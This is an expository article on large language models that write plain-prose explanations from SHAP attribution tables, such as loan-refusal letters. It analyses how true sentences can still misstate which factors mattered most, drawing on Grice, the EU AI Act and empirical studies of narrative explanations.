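# Language models as writers of explanations from structured evidence: fluency and distorted emphasis

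## Structured evidence and the model that writes it up

Banks, schools and employers use machine-learning models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will default or an employee will leave. Most of these models are too complicated for a person to see why they made a particular prediction, so researchers have built tools that score the inputs or internal parts that drove a model's output. The scores come in a fixed form, usually a table with one row per input or, for a language model, a graph of internal components with weighted links. Such output is *structured evidence*, which a reader can check item by item.

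Few loan applicants can do much with a table of scores, so developers often ask a large language model to explain the table in a few paragraphs of plain prose. A model used this way is a *synthesis layer*, which puts the results of other tools into words but does none of the analysis itself. Its output is a *narrative*. A narrative can repeat every figure correctly and still give the reader the wrong idea of which figures mattered most, which is called an *emphasis error* here.

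### From a prediction to a paragraph

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, ran the whole sequence on records of loan applications from 1970s Germany. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, estimated each applicant's probability of being a bad credit risk, and an estimate of 25% or more meant refusal. One applicant's estimate was 70%. Software then computed an *attribution* for each input, a signed number for how far that input pushed the estimate up or down. It sorted the inputs by the absolute size of their attributions and kept the top three.

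The prompt contained those three inputs, a description of the data, a short lesson on how to read the scores, the applicant's full profile alongside figures for accepted applicants, the 70% estimate and the 25% threshold. The explanation had to cover the ranking and direction of the three inputs in at most 250 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of five language models in the study, wrote that the most influential factor was the length of the loan, which was 48 months compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants. It ranked the checking account balance second and the applicant's credit history third, and said the credit history had helped a little.

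That prompt forbade the language model to print the attributions. The model received their exact sizes, but the applicant got only phrases like "most influential" and "second most important", and had to infer from them how much more one factor mattered than another.

The details vary between research groups. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) cut the table to four inputs and sorted it before giving it to the language model. Each row contained the input's attribution, its value, its average value in the training data and a short description.

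In an invented example, the bank's model uses five inputs to estimate an applicant's default risk at 70%, compared with 40% for the average applicant. The attributions are in percentage points.

| Input | Attribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 40% |
| Loan length | +20 | 60% |
| Low savings | +9 | 69% |
| Recent credit enquiries | +5 | 74% |
| Long employment | −3 | 71% |
| Housing | −1 | 70% |

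Loan length's attribution of 20 points is larger than the other four combined, which total 18 points ignoring their signs. A top-three cut like the one Van den Bulck and colleagues used would keep the three inputs that raised the risk and drop the two that lowered it. The figures left in the prompt would then add up to 74% instead of 70%.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

The numbers in such a table most often come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on an older result in game theory about how to share out a joint payoff among players. The players here are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the *baseline*, the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the inputs. SHAP guarantees that the shares add up:

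$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction, $\phi_0$ the baseline, $M$ the number of inputs and $\phi_i$ the attribution of input $i$. For the loan applicant, 70 = 40 + 20 + 9 + 5 − 3 − 1. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

Each input's share is harder to calculate, because the effect of learning one input usually depends on which others are already known. Suppose the model used only loan length and savings, and the applicant's risk came out at 69%. If we reveal loan length first, the expected risk rises 22 points, from 40% to 62%, and savings then add 7. If we reveal savings first, it rises 11 points, to 51%, and loan length then adds 18. SHAP averages each input's contribution over both orders, which gives 20 points for loan length and 9 for savings.

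The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, and $S$ is any subset that leaves out input $i$. $f_S(x)$ is the average prediction when one knows only the inputs in $S$, so the bracket is the change in that prediction from also learning input $i$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Five inputs have 120 orders, and the sum for each input runs over 16 subsets.

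Lundberg and Lee showed that averaging over orders is the only additive division with three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) carefully restates this result. The first property is local accuracy, and the second is that an absent input gets zero. The third, consistency, requires that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

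In practice, the tools approximate, because the number of subsets doubles with every added input and few models accept a record with gaps. Software has to fill those gaps, and it commonly does so by treating the inputs as independent of one another and drawing values from the data at large. The averages may then include unrealistic combinations of values, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. An attribution of +20 can therefore be inaccurate even though the column still adds up.

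All five attributions in the table are in percentage points of predicted risk, so a writer can compare them and say that loan length counted for more than twice as much as savings. The evidence therefore fixes the relative importance of the items before anyone writes the explanation.

### What to say and how to say it

Data-to-text generation, which turns data into prose, is much older than large language models. Early systems wrote weather forecasts, business letters and summaries of hospital records. Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale divided the work into six tasks in *Building applied natural language generation systems* (1997), and this division became standard.

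| Task | Choice | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Content determination | Which facts to include | Loan length, savings and enquiries, but no housing |
| Text structuring | Their order | Loan length first |
| Sentence aggregation | Which facts share a sentence | Savings and enquiries together |
| Lexicalisation | Words for each fact | "Drove up", "raised" or "nudged" |
| Referring expressions | How to name things | "The length of your loan", then "it" |
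| Linguistic realisation | Grammar | A well-formed sentence |

Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, call the decisions at the top of this list "early" and those at the bottom "late". Early decisions, such as selection and order, concern the data, while late ones, such as word choice, concern language. Both affect emphasis. A writer can play down loan length by mentioning it last, or by mentioning it first but writing that it "nudged" the risk.

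Builders of these systems thought the early decisions mattered most to readers. In *A Two-stage Model for Content Determination*, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues judged that most users would probably prefer the right content badly worded to the wrong content nicely worded, but they did not test this. Their observations of a professional weather forecaster show how much can go into choosing content. The data gave a wind speed of 19 knots, but the forecaster wrote 20–24, knowing how readers would use the number. Crews on the oil rigs that received the forecast changed some procedures, including those for docking supply boats, once the wind passed 20 knots, and a wind averaging 19 would often blow harder than that.

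In the classic systems, each task had its own module with hand-written rules. Someone could find out why a report left out a fact by looking at the content module's output. Neural networks changed this in the 2010s by learning to map data to finished text in one step. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, objected that such networks had no explicit model of what to say or in what order. They got better summaries of basketball games from a network that first produced a content plan and then wrote from it.

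A year later, *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared the two designs on turning sets of up to seven simple facts into short texts. The researchers trained two types of neural network both ways, once as a chain of separate steps and once end to end. Two of the researchers read a sample of the output without knowing which system had written it. About two thirds of the texts from the stepwise systems contained all the input facts, against 47% and 39% for the end-to-end systems. Between 41% and 53% of the end-to-end texts also contained material that was not in the input, compared with 1% and 8% of the stepwise ones. For example, given facts about the Swedish singer Ace Wilder, one end-to-end network wrote about a test pilot born in Dallas.

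Those were small networks with limited training data, and their worst failures were on subjects absent from that data. Large language models rarely fail so badly. The five that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested mentioned between 94% and almost 100% of the top three inputs. But the separate content plan of earlier systems is still missing. A prompted language model selects, orders and words the material in a single pass, so nobody can inspect the selection separately from the text. In *EpiNarrate*, Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) point to the same weakness in systems that paste a table into a prompt, where the language model chooses which comparisons to make and nothing ensures they are valid.

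Their own system, for public-health reports on COVID-19 projections, uses code to work out the legitimate comparisons and shortlist the surprising ones before a language model writes anything. But in a later step, the language model has to pick the two or three findings that matter most for policy. In the credit pipeline, too, a cut-off in code narrowed the selection but left the model some choice. Code chose the top three inputs, but the prompt also included the applicant's whole profile, and the narrative about the 48-month loan mentioned the amount borrowed, which was not among the three.

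### Wording the evidence or guessing at it

Without an attribution tool, a language model given an applicant's file and asked why the bank said no would be guessing, though its answer would probably be fluent and sensible. It would know only what usually counts against borrowers, not how this bank's model works. Researchers at MIT designed their system, Explingo, to avoid this problem. Its language model only rewrites an existing SHAP explanation, which leaves it less room to introduce errors, as Alexandra Zytek, who led the work, explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*.

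In real narratives the line between the two is less clear, because developers often ask for some of both. The prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote asked for short suggestions about why each input might have had its effect. They call these suggestions *assumptions* and separate them from content that can be checked against the table. "The length of your loan raised your risk" can be checked. If the sentence continues "because more can go wrong over four years", the reader sees one smooth sentence, but the second half comes from the language model's general knowledge, and nothing in the table supports or contradicts it.

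Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cite work in which a language model produced faithful explanations from well-chosen examples of another model's predictions, without any attributions. In this arrangement, the language model does the analysis as well as the writing, and there is no table of attributions to check the result against.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to a model's prediction, from *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example of plausibility alone, which resembles the cases here, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations explains a model's decision after the fact, and nothing in that set-up ensures that the explanation is true of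 the model. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a setting like a courtroom, where a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the real reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's usefulness to people does not show that it is faithful to the model. In their thought experiment, a tool highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people to rate faithfulness, arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Since no explanation of a complex model can be perfectly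 faithful, they propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Measuring those degrees is still an unsolved problem. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and the results can change from one task or model to the next, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

When a language model writes a narrative from a table, the table may misdescribe the model being explained, and the narrative may separately misreport the table. Suppose the bank's model gave savings 17 points and loan length 12, but SHAP's approximations turned these into 9 and 20. A narrative that put loan length first would be faithful to the table but wrong about the model. If it put savings first, it would misreport the table and be right about the model only by luck. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume that the table is correct and test only the narrative against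 it. That is a large assumption, given how SHAP values are approximated, and a high score on their tests does not show that the table is accurate.

The assumption makes the second link much easier to study than the first. Anyone with the five attributions can see whether a paragraph put loan length first, whereas nobody can look inside the bank's model and see its reasons listed.

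## What an emphasis error is

*Emphasis* is the relative importance that a text conveys for each factor behind a decision. A table of attributions indicates each factor's importance by the size of its number. An emphasis error is a mismatch between the importance conveyed by the text and the importance indicated by the table. This definition doesn't depend on the writer's intentions, so it applies to a language model whether or not the model has any.

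In the invented loan case, loan length added 20 points to the applicant's estimated risk, low savings added 9 and recent credit enquiries added 5. Long employment subtracted 3 points and housing subtracted 1. The applicant has €400 in savings and wants a 48-month loan with repayments of €250 a month. Lenders have checked the applicant's credit record three times in the past six months. On average, approved applicants have €3,000 in savings, borrow for 24 months and have had one such check.

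### How a text conveys importance

A writer can make a factor look more or less important in at least six ways.

| Channel | In line with the attributions | Out of line with them |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "The length of your loan and your low savings raised your risk." | "Your low savings and your recent credit enquiries raised your risk." |
| Order | "The length of your loan raised your risk, and so did your low savings." | "Your low savings raised your risk, and so did the length of your loan." |
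| Space | "At 48 months, your loan would run twice as long as the average approved loan. Your savings are also low." | "At €400, your savings are less than a seventh of the average for approved applicants. Your loan is also long." |
| Strength words | "The length of your loan greatly increased your risk." | "The length of your loan played a part in your risk." |
| Tone | "Your savings are below the average for approved applicants." | "Unfortunately, your savings are worryingly low." |
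| Causal connectives | "Your risk came out at 70%, partly because your savings are low." | "Your savings are low, so your risk came out at 70%." |

All twelve examples are true, or at least defensible. Those on the right either play up savings or play down the length of the loan.

Errors in strength words come closest to false statements. "Played a part" is true of a factor that added 20 points, but it would also be true of one that added half a point. "Played a minor part" would be false of the 20-point factor. The word "so" in the last row instead presents low savings as enough to explain the whole 70%, when they added only 9 points.

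Space is usually limited, so saying more about one thing means saying less about another. Van den Bulck and colleagues saw this in narratives for rejected law-school applicants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes correctly told the applicant that gender and race had played no role in the decision. But within the 250-word limit, narratives that included this statement mentioned about 11% of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 24% for narratives without it.

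Tone can change while the evidence stays the same. Van den Bulck and colleagues also took the records of girls whom a model had predicted would fail the school year and relabelled them as boys. The model did not use sex as an input, so the attributions did not change. GPT-4.1 still wrote less positive explanations for the relabelled pupils, with average tone falling from 0.44 to 0.36 on a scale from −1 (all opinion words negative) to 1 (all positive). A less positive explanation probably makes the unfavourable factors seem more important, although the study did not test how readers reacted.

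The channels can also conflict. A paragraph may open with savings and then continue, "but the length of your loan mattered most." The explicit ranking overrides the order, so the reader still gets the right idea. It therefore makes more sense to judge the impression the whole text leaves than to judge one channel alone.

### A misleading explanation made of true sentences

Suppose the bank sends the applicant this explanation, which is exactly 100 words long:

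> Your low level of savings raised your estimated risk of default. You have €400 in savings, whereas approved applicants have an average of €3,000. That is a gap of €2,600. Your current savings would cover one monthly repayment of €250 but not a second. Savings of €3,000 would cover twelve such repayments, or the whole first year of the loan.
>
> Recent credit enquiries also raised your risk. Lenders checked your credit record three times in the past six months, while approved applicants averaged one check.
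>
> The 48-month length of the loan also raised your estimated risk of default.

The explanation spends 60 words on savings, 25 on enquiries and 15 on loan length. Dividing the 100 words in proportion to the three attributions would have given loan length 59, savings 26 and enquiries 15. A good explanation need not follow the proportions that closely, since some factors take longer to explain, but this one puts loan length, the largest factor, last, gives it the fewest words and calls it "another factor".

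A fact-checker who checked the eight sentences one by one would pass them all. The attributions for savings, enquiries and loan length are all positive, as the text implies. The amounts match the file, and the arithmetic is right. The checker would also pass the sentences in any other order, or with the one about loan length deleted.

Such a check does catch misreadings of the table. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied answers in which a language model cited the wrong cell or skipped a row it needed. Nine fairly small models made at least one such mistake in 6% to 46% of their answers to one set of questions about tables. Comparing those answers with the table can reveal the mistakes, but the same comparison would find none in the bank's letter, where every cell is right.

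The applicant would reasonably conclude that low savings were the main reason for the refusal, and might spend a year saving €2,600 before applying again for the same 48-month loan. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is 55% or more. Subtracting the whole contribution of savings would leave 61%, still a refusal, whereas subtracting the contribution of loan length would leave 50%. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because an attribution does not predict what would happen if the input changed, and the bank would have to run its model again to be sure. But the applicant would have no reason, from the letter, to ask about a shorter loan.

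In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue that sorting statements into supported and unsupported is too coarse even for simple questions. They gave four commercial AI systems a report on an invented company and asked for its quarterly revenue. One system repeated the figure, one added some of the surrounding text, one rounded the figure, and one paraphrased it, treating "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing. All four answers were supported, but in different ways. A question like "Is the company doing well?" is harder because the writer has to decide which facts count as evidence.

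Their remedy is to label how each statement follows from its source, for example as a quotation, a paraphrase or a deduction. The labels would help a reader decide which statements to check, but they would not reveal the error in the bank's letter, which consists of paraphrases and simple sums. They also warn that anyone who splits a text into separate claims has to choose how small to make the pieces and how much context each should keep. The letter's error is in the order of its sentences and the number of words on each factor, and splitting the letter into sentences discards both. Comparing the order of the factors in the letter with the table would reveal the error.

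### Does truth in every sentence make an explanation faithful?

The bank could defend its letter with a short argument:

1. Every sentence in the letter is true.
2. The letter conveys only what its sentences state.
3. An explanation is faithful to the evidence if everything it conveys agrees with the evidence.
4. So the letter is faithful to the evidence.

The problem with the argument is its second premise. The conclusion follows from the premises, the first premise is true, and the third is a fair account of what faithfulness to the evidence means.

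The philosopher Paul Grice used the term *conversational implicature* for what speakers convey without stating it. As Sarkar and colleagues summarise the idea, listeners go beyond the literal words by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs, keeps to what is relevant and puts it in a sensible order. In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Both statements are true, but the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because a cooperative referee would have mentioned any strengths in the subject.

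The loan applicant reasons in the same way. The applicant assumes that a bank trying to be helpful will put the main reason first and explain it most fully. The bank put savings first and gave them 60 words, so the applicant concludes that savings were the main reason. The letter implies this without stating it, and it is false, so the second premise fails.

Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature. The bank could have opened with "We list these factors in no particular order", or, better, with "The length of your loan counted most." The applicant would then have had no reason to read a ranking into the order of the paragraphs.

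The bank might define faithfulness more narrowly, so that an explanation is faithful if everything it *states* agrees with the evidence. The argument then works, but its conclusion is much less useful to the applicant, who will decide what to do next based on the overall impression. The bank might also object that implicature depends on a speaker's intentions, which a language model may not have, but the applicant will still read the letter as coming from a bank. Grice's account suggests which way people infer importance from order and length, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly they do so.

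### Cases near the boundary

A reversed direction is better counted as a separate kind of error. Suppose the letter had included the sentence "Your long employment raised your risk," when in the table employment lowered the risk by 3 points. The sentence is not an invented fact, since employment is in the table and did affect the estimate, but it is false, and a sentence-by-sentence check would catch it. In 86% of the wrong directions that Van den Bulck and colleagues found, the language model made this mistake of presenting a favourable factor as a reason for the adverse decision.

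A writer can create the same false belief without writing a false sentence. A refusal letter might read, "The model considered the length of your loan, your savings and your employment." The letter contains an emphasis error because most readers would take all three as reasons for the refusal, when the table shows that employment did not contribute to it.

Leaving out housing would hardly distort the emphasis, even if it broke a promise by the bank to list all five factors. Housing is a minor factor, accounting for 1 point out of 38 when all five attributions are added up without their signs. If a short letter does not mention it, the reader will assume that it mattered little or not at all, which is close to the truth. Yang and colleagues draw a similar line for table questions, where an omission is an error only if the missing item belongs to a subset that the task requires.

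Small omissions can add up, though. A letter that lists only the top three factors leaves out both employment and housing, and so gives the impression that nothing counted in the applicant's favour.

*A near tie.* Suppose the table instead showed that savings added 9 points and enquiries 8.8. A letter that put enquiries first would have the order wrong, but the reader would lose almost nothing. Attribution tools rely on approximations, so a gap of 0.2 points may not be real. Calling savings the main reason and enquiries a side issue would be the serious mistake, even though the order would be right. An emphasis error is worse the further the reader's impression departs from the sizes in the table, so a letter that swaps loan length and savings from the original table is much worse than one that swaps two nearly equal factors.

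A factor that contributed little to a refusal may be the only one the applicant can change. Suppose the bank offers this loan only over 48 months, and the applicant can't save more this year. The applicant can still stop applying for credit elsewhere and let the recent enquiries drop out of the record, although they added only 5 points. A letter that devoted half its length to enquiries would give useful advice but explain the refusal poorly.

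The bank can avoid the conflict by stating the ranking before giving the advice: "The length of your loan counted most. The factor you can change soonest is your recent credit enquiries, which had a smaller effect." It can then spend the rest of the letter on enquiries without misleading anyone.

### The objection that no emphasis is neutral

The case of the changeable factor suggests a more general objection, that importance depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant planning to reapply cares about what can change. A regulator looking for discrimination may care most about housing, in case it stands in for ethnicity. An engineer may also start with housing, because an input that should have had no effect moved the estimate by a point. If each reader needs a different ranking, there may be no correct emphasis for a text to depart from.

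The objection applies to the table as well as the text. The table's baseline is the average applicant. If the baseline were approved applicants only, the numbers would be different and their order might be too. Van den Bulck and colleagues judged figures for accepted applicants a more relevant comparison for someone who had been turned down, whereas earlier work, including that of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, used figures for the whole dataset.

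The objection is right that no emphasis suits every purpose, but an emphasis can still be wrong for a given purpose. If the bank decides that a letter should explain why the model gave this applicant a high risk, the table shows which factor came first, and a letter that suggests it was savings is wrong. Another letter, written to advise the applicant, can have a different emphasis without contradicting the first. The bank has to choose the purpose before anyone writes the text, because otherwise it could excuse almost any letter afterwards by naming a purpose the letter happens to serve.

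Sometimes the law makes that choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

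On a plain reading, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed many of the Act's rules that July, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 86*, shows no change to the article. For systems such as credit scoring, the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own date keep the general start date.

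It is less certain whether the article already binds a particular lender. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that its credit model does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027. In addition, the Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before Chapter III's start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities.

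Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an algorithm had rated a woman too great a financial risk for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of such automated decisions that is detailed enough for them to use their other rights. Under either law, then, the reader needs the explanation to judge whether the decision was sound and whether to challenge it.

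"Main elements" is still a loose standard, because Article 86 does not define the phrase or require a ranking. BEUC wants official guidelines on what an explanation must contain. The phrase also refers to the decision, not just the model's estimate. If a loan officer weighed something that was never in the model, even a perfect account of the SHAP table would leave it out.

Even so, the standard is clear enough to judge the bank's letter by. Suppose the applicant had asked for a 24-month loan but a clerk typed 48. The largest attribution in the table would then rest on a mistake, and the applicant would have good grounds for a challenge. The letter mentions the 48 months in its last sentence, but an applicant checking the bank's facts would most likely start with the savings balance, which is correct.

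## What readers gain from fluent prose

Researchers claim that readers prefer prose to tables and charts, understand it better, make better decisions with it, and get context from it that the numbers lack. There is plenty of evidence that readers prefer prose. The evidence that they understand it better comes mostly from one survey, and experiments have so far found no improvement in their decisions. The benefit of added context is the hardest to test, because context can make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

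### Do readers prefer it?

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, a system in which GPT-4 turns the output of an explainable AI (XAI) tool into a short narrative. For tabular data, the prompt contained the SHAP value of every input, along with instructions to explain only the most important ones, in at most eight sentences, and to end with a summary.

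In one survey, 66 people without data-science training read narratives explaining a model's predictions, such as why it had predicted that a student would fail mathematics. They found the narrative convincing in 93.2% of cases. But they answered a yes-or-no question, and they saw the student's details without the SHAP values or a chart. They therefore could not check the narrative's emphasis or say whether they preferred it to a chart.

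In a second survey, 36 data scientists also received the SHAP values and a plot, and they called the narratives convincing in 77.8% of their answers. While 91.7% expected narratives to make a general audience more confident in its understanding, only 38.9% said the same about their own. In a later survey of 68 people who had used both formats, 79.0% preferred narratives to plots for ease, and 85.3% preferred them as something they would like to use.

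These surveys measured preference and plausibility, but a plausible story can contain a clear factual error. Martens and colleagues describe their stories as natural and detailed enough for lay readers. Their sample narrative about a rejected loan applicant places the applicant in "their own house", although the accompanying table lists the applicant's housing as rented.

### Do they understand more?

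The survey of 68 people also tested comprehension. The participants played bank employees and answered each of four questions twice, once from a story and once from a SHAP plot, with a different loan applicant each time.

| Question | Story | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes why the applicant got this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two inputs probably affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
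| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| What credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first three rows give the share of correct answers, and the last gives the share of people whose decision matched the model's. Only the first two differences were statistically significant.

The 50-point gain on the first question is the best evidence that prose helps readers understand a prediction. The correct answers came from the model's behaviour, so the stories must usually have conveyed the right reasons. But the question suited the stories, because GPT-4 had to end each one with a summary. Story readers therefore picked a summary just after reading one, while plot readers had to work it out from the bars. Including a summary helps readers, but it also makes them depend on GPT-4 having summarised correctly.

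A newer study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), measured how well people feel they understand a model. It showed 128 people seven explanation charts, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text. The gain was largest among people who had the least experience with such charts. The study asked no questions with right answers, so it can't show whether people understood more or only felt that they did.

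Trust in the predictions also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01, and better understanding may not be the only reason. The prompt included an instruction to mention any relevant accuracy improvements. In the text about a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good boards and on faulty ones) from 88.6% to 96.3%. This improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain anything about the board in the heatmap.

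### Do they decide better?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people each make 20 decisions about whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also read its explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group.

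The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. That would explain why the extra reliance didn't help, even though the predictions were right about 70% of the time.

In this experiment, GPT-4o explained its own predictions without a table of attributions to work from. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how fluent reasons affect people, but it doesn't show whether narratives based on SHAP values would do better.

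*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP values, but had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stand in for human readers. The predictions were forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In one test, the language models estimated how far off a forecast was, given the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's past error rates. They were right 45.0% of the time without a narrative and 47.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. With a narrative about a different week, they were right 45.8% of the time. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. The narratives seem to have raised confidence whether or not they were about the forecast being judged, although the evidence that the mismatched one did so was borderline.

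The result was worse in another test, in which the researchers altered the household's past consumption figures so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks high. This made the forecasts unreliable. The stand-ins spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative and 15% with one. On unaltered data, they correctly accepted 95.0% of forecasts without a narrative and 98.3% with one. Narratives seem to have made them more willing to call any forecast reliable, which did little harm except when the data was bad. The narratives for the altered weeks matched their SHAP values, so checking them against the table would not have revealed the problem.

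Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be larger with human readers, but they have not tested any. Their result is best taken as a reason to run the same experiment on people.

### What does the added context contribute?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note that the XAIstories narratives do more than summarise numbers, because GPT-4 adds context and reasoning from its general knowledge. A bank can check added figures, such as the length of the average approved loan, but it can't use its table of attributions to confirm an added reason why an input mattered.

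*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what future narratives might add. Suppose a model predicts a higher price for a house because it was built in 1930. The narrative could explain that older houses in this market sell for more because of their better building materials and unique history. That explanation is sensible, but the model might have learned that the older houses in its data stand closer to the city centre. The SHAP value for the year of construction would be the same either way. Five of the data scientists who reviewed XAIstories raised this kind of objection, and one complained of "postulating beyond the facts".

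Martens and colleagues also measured how convincing such reasoning is without any evidence from the tool. In a survey with 82 usable responses, people saw pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled, wrote their own explanation of each mistake, and compared it with one by GPT-4. One picture showed a lighthouse that the classifier had called a missile. The explanation tool showed that blurring the cloud changed the label. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might look like a missile's trail when it was given this finding, but attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's long shape when it was not.

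Both stories sound reasonable, but only the first uses what the tool found. Across all the pictures, 75.4% of respondents judged the stories based on the tool's findings at least as convincing as their own. The figure was 66.8% for the stories written without the findings, so most of what made the stories convincing did not depend on the evidence.

General knowledge would be most valuable if it led a language model to warn the reader that something looked wrong. In the electricity experiment, the models writing the narratives presumably had enough general knowledge to recognise unusually low winter consumption, but according to Lukassen and colleagues, they instead wrote up the misleading attributions as if they made sense.

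### Quality scores and missing evidence

Many studies of narratives have no readers at all, and a second language model grades the text. Explingo, the system from MIT, works this way. Its *narrator* is GPT-4o, which receives the largest SHAP values, a short description of the prediction task and, optionally, a few example narratives in the desired style. Its *grader*, also GPT-4o except for a simple word count, scores the result on four criteria:

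- **Accuracy:** whether the stated values and directions match the SHAP explanation.
- **Completeness:** whether the narrative includes every input it was given, with its value and direction.
- **Fluency:** how closely the style matches the hand-written examples.
- **Conciseness:** how few words the narrative uses per input.

Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy and completeness grades on two sets of 50 human-labelled narratives, and the grades matched the labels 96% of the time on each. They then produced 2,197 narratives from 169 SHAP explanations. With the same basic prompt, adding five hand-written examples raised average fluency from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4 but lowered accuracy from 4.0 to 3.1. Grading errors probably caused some of that drop. The grader could not verify phrases like "the larger file size" because it wasn't given typical file sizes, and it marked a correct sentence about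 poisonous mushrooms as wrong.

None of the four criteria covers emphasis. The invented bank's misleading letter would get full marks for accuracy, and also for completeness if the narrator had received only the three inputs the letter mentions. Zytek and colleagues once proposed a grade for narratives that were "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because "misleading" was too subjective for people or language models to apply consistently. Later researchers have built more specific scores for faithfulness to the evidence.

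To test what a quality score measures, researchers can remove the attributions from the prompt and see how far the score falls. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *From XAI to Stories*, a factorial study that combined four forecasting models, three language models and eight ways of prompting to produce 660 explanations of electricity forecasts. Some prompts included attributions from SHAP or from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, and others included none. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded each explanation from 1 to 5.

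| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Removing the attributions lowered the average by 0.04. The change was statistically significant only for relevance to experts, and helpfulness was slightly higher without the attributions. The choice of language model affected the average far more, with values from 3.90 for Llama-3-8B to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1.

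The language models that received no attributions still had the forecast, the inputs and the forecasting model's past error rates, so they could write something sensible without knowing which input moved the forecast most. Even the accuracy score stayed at 4.49, because the graders compared each text only with the information in its prompt. A score that hardly changes when the attributions are removed mainly reflects how clear and reasonable the text sounds. Lukassen and colleagues caution that they measured the quality of the explanations, not their usefulness.

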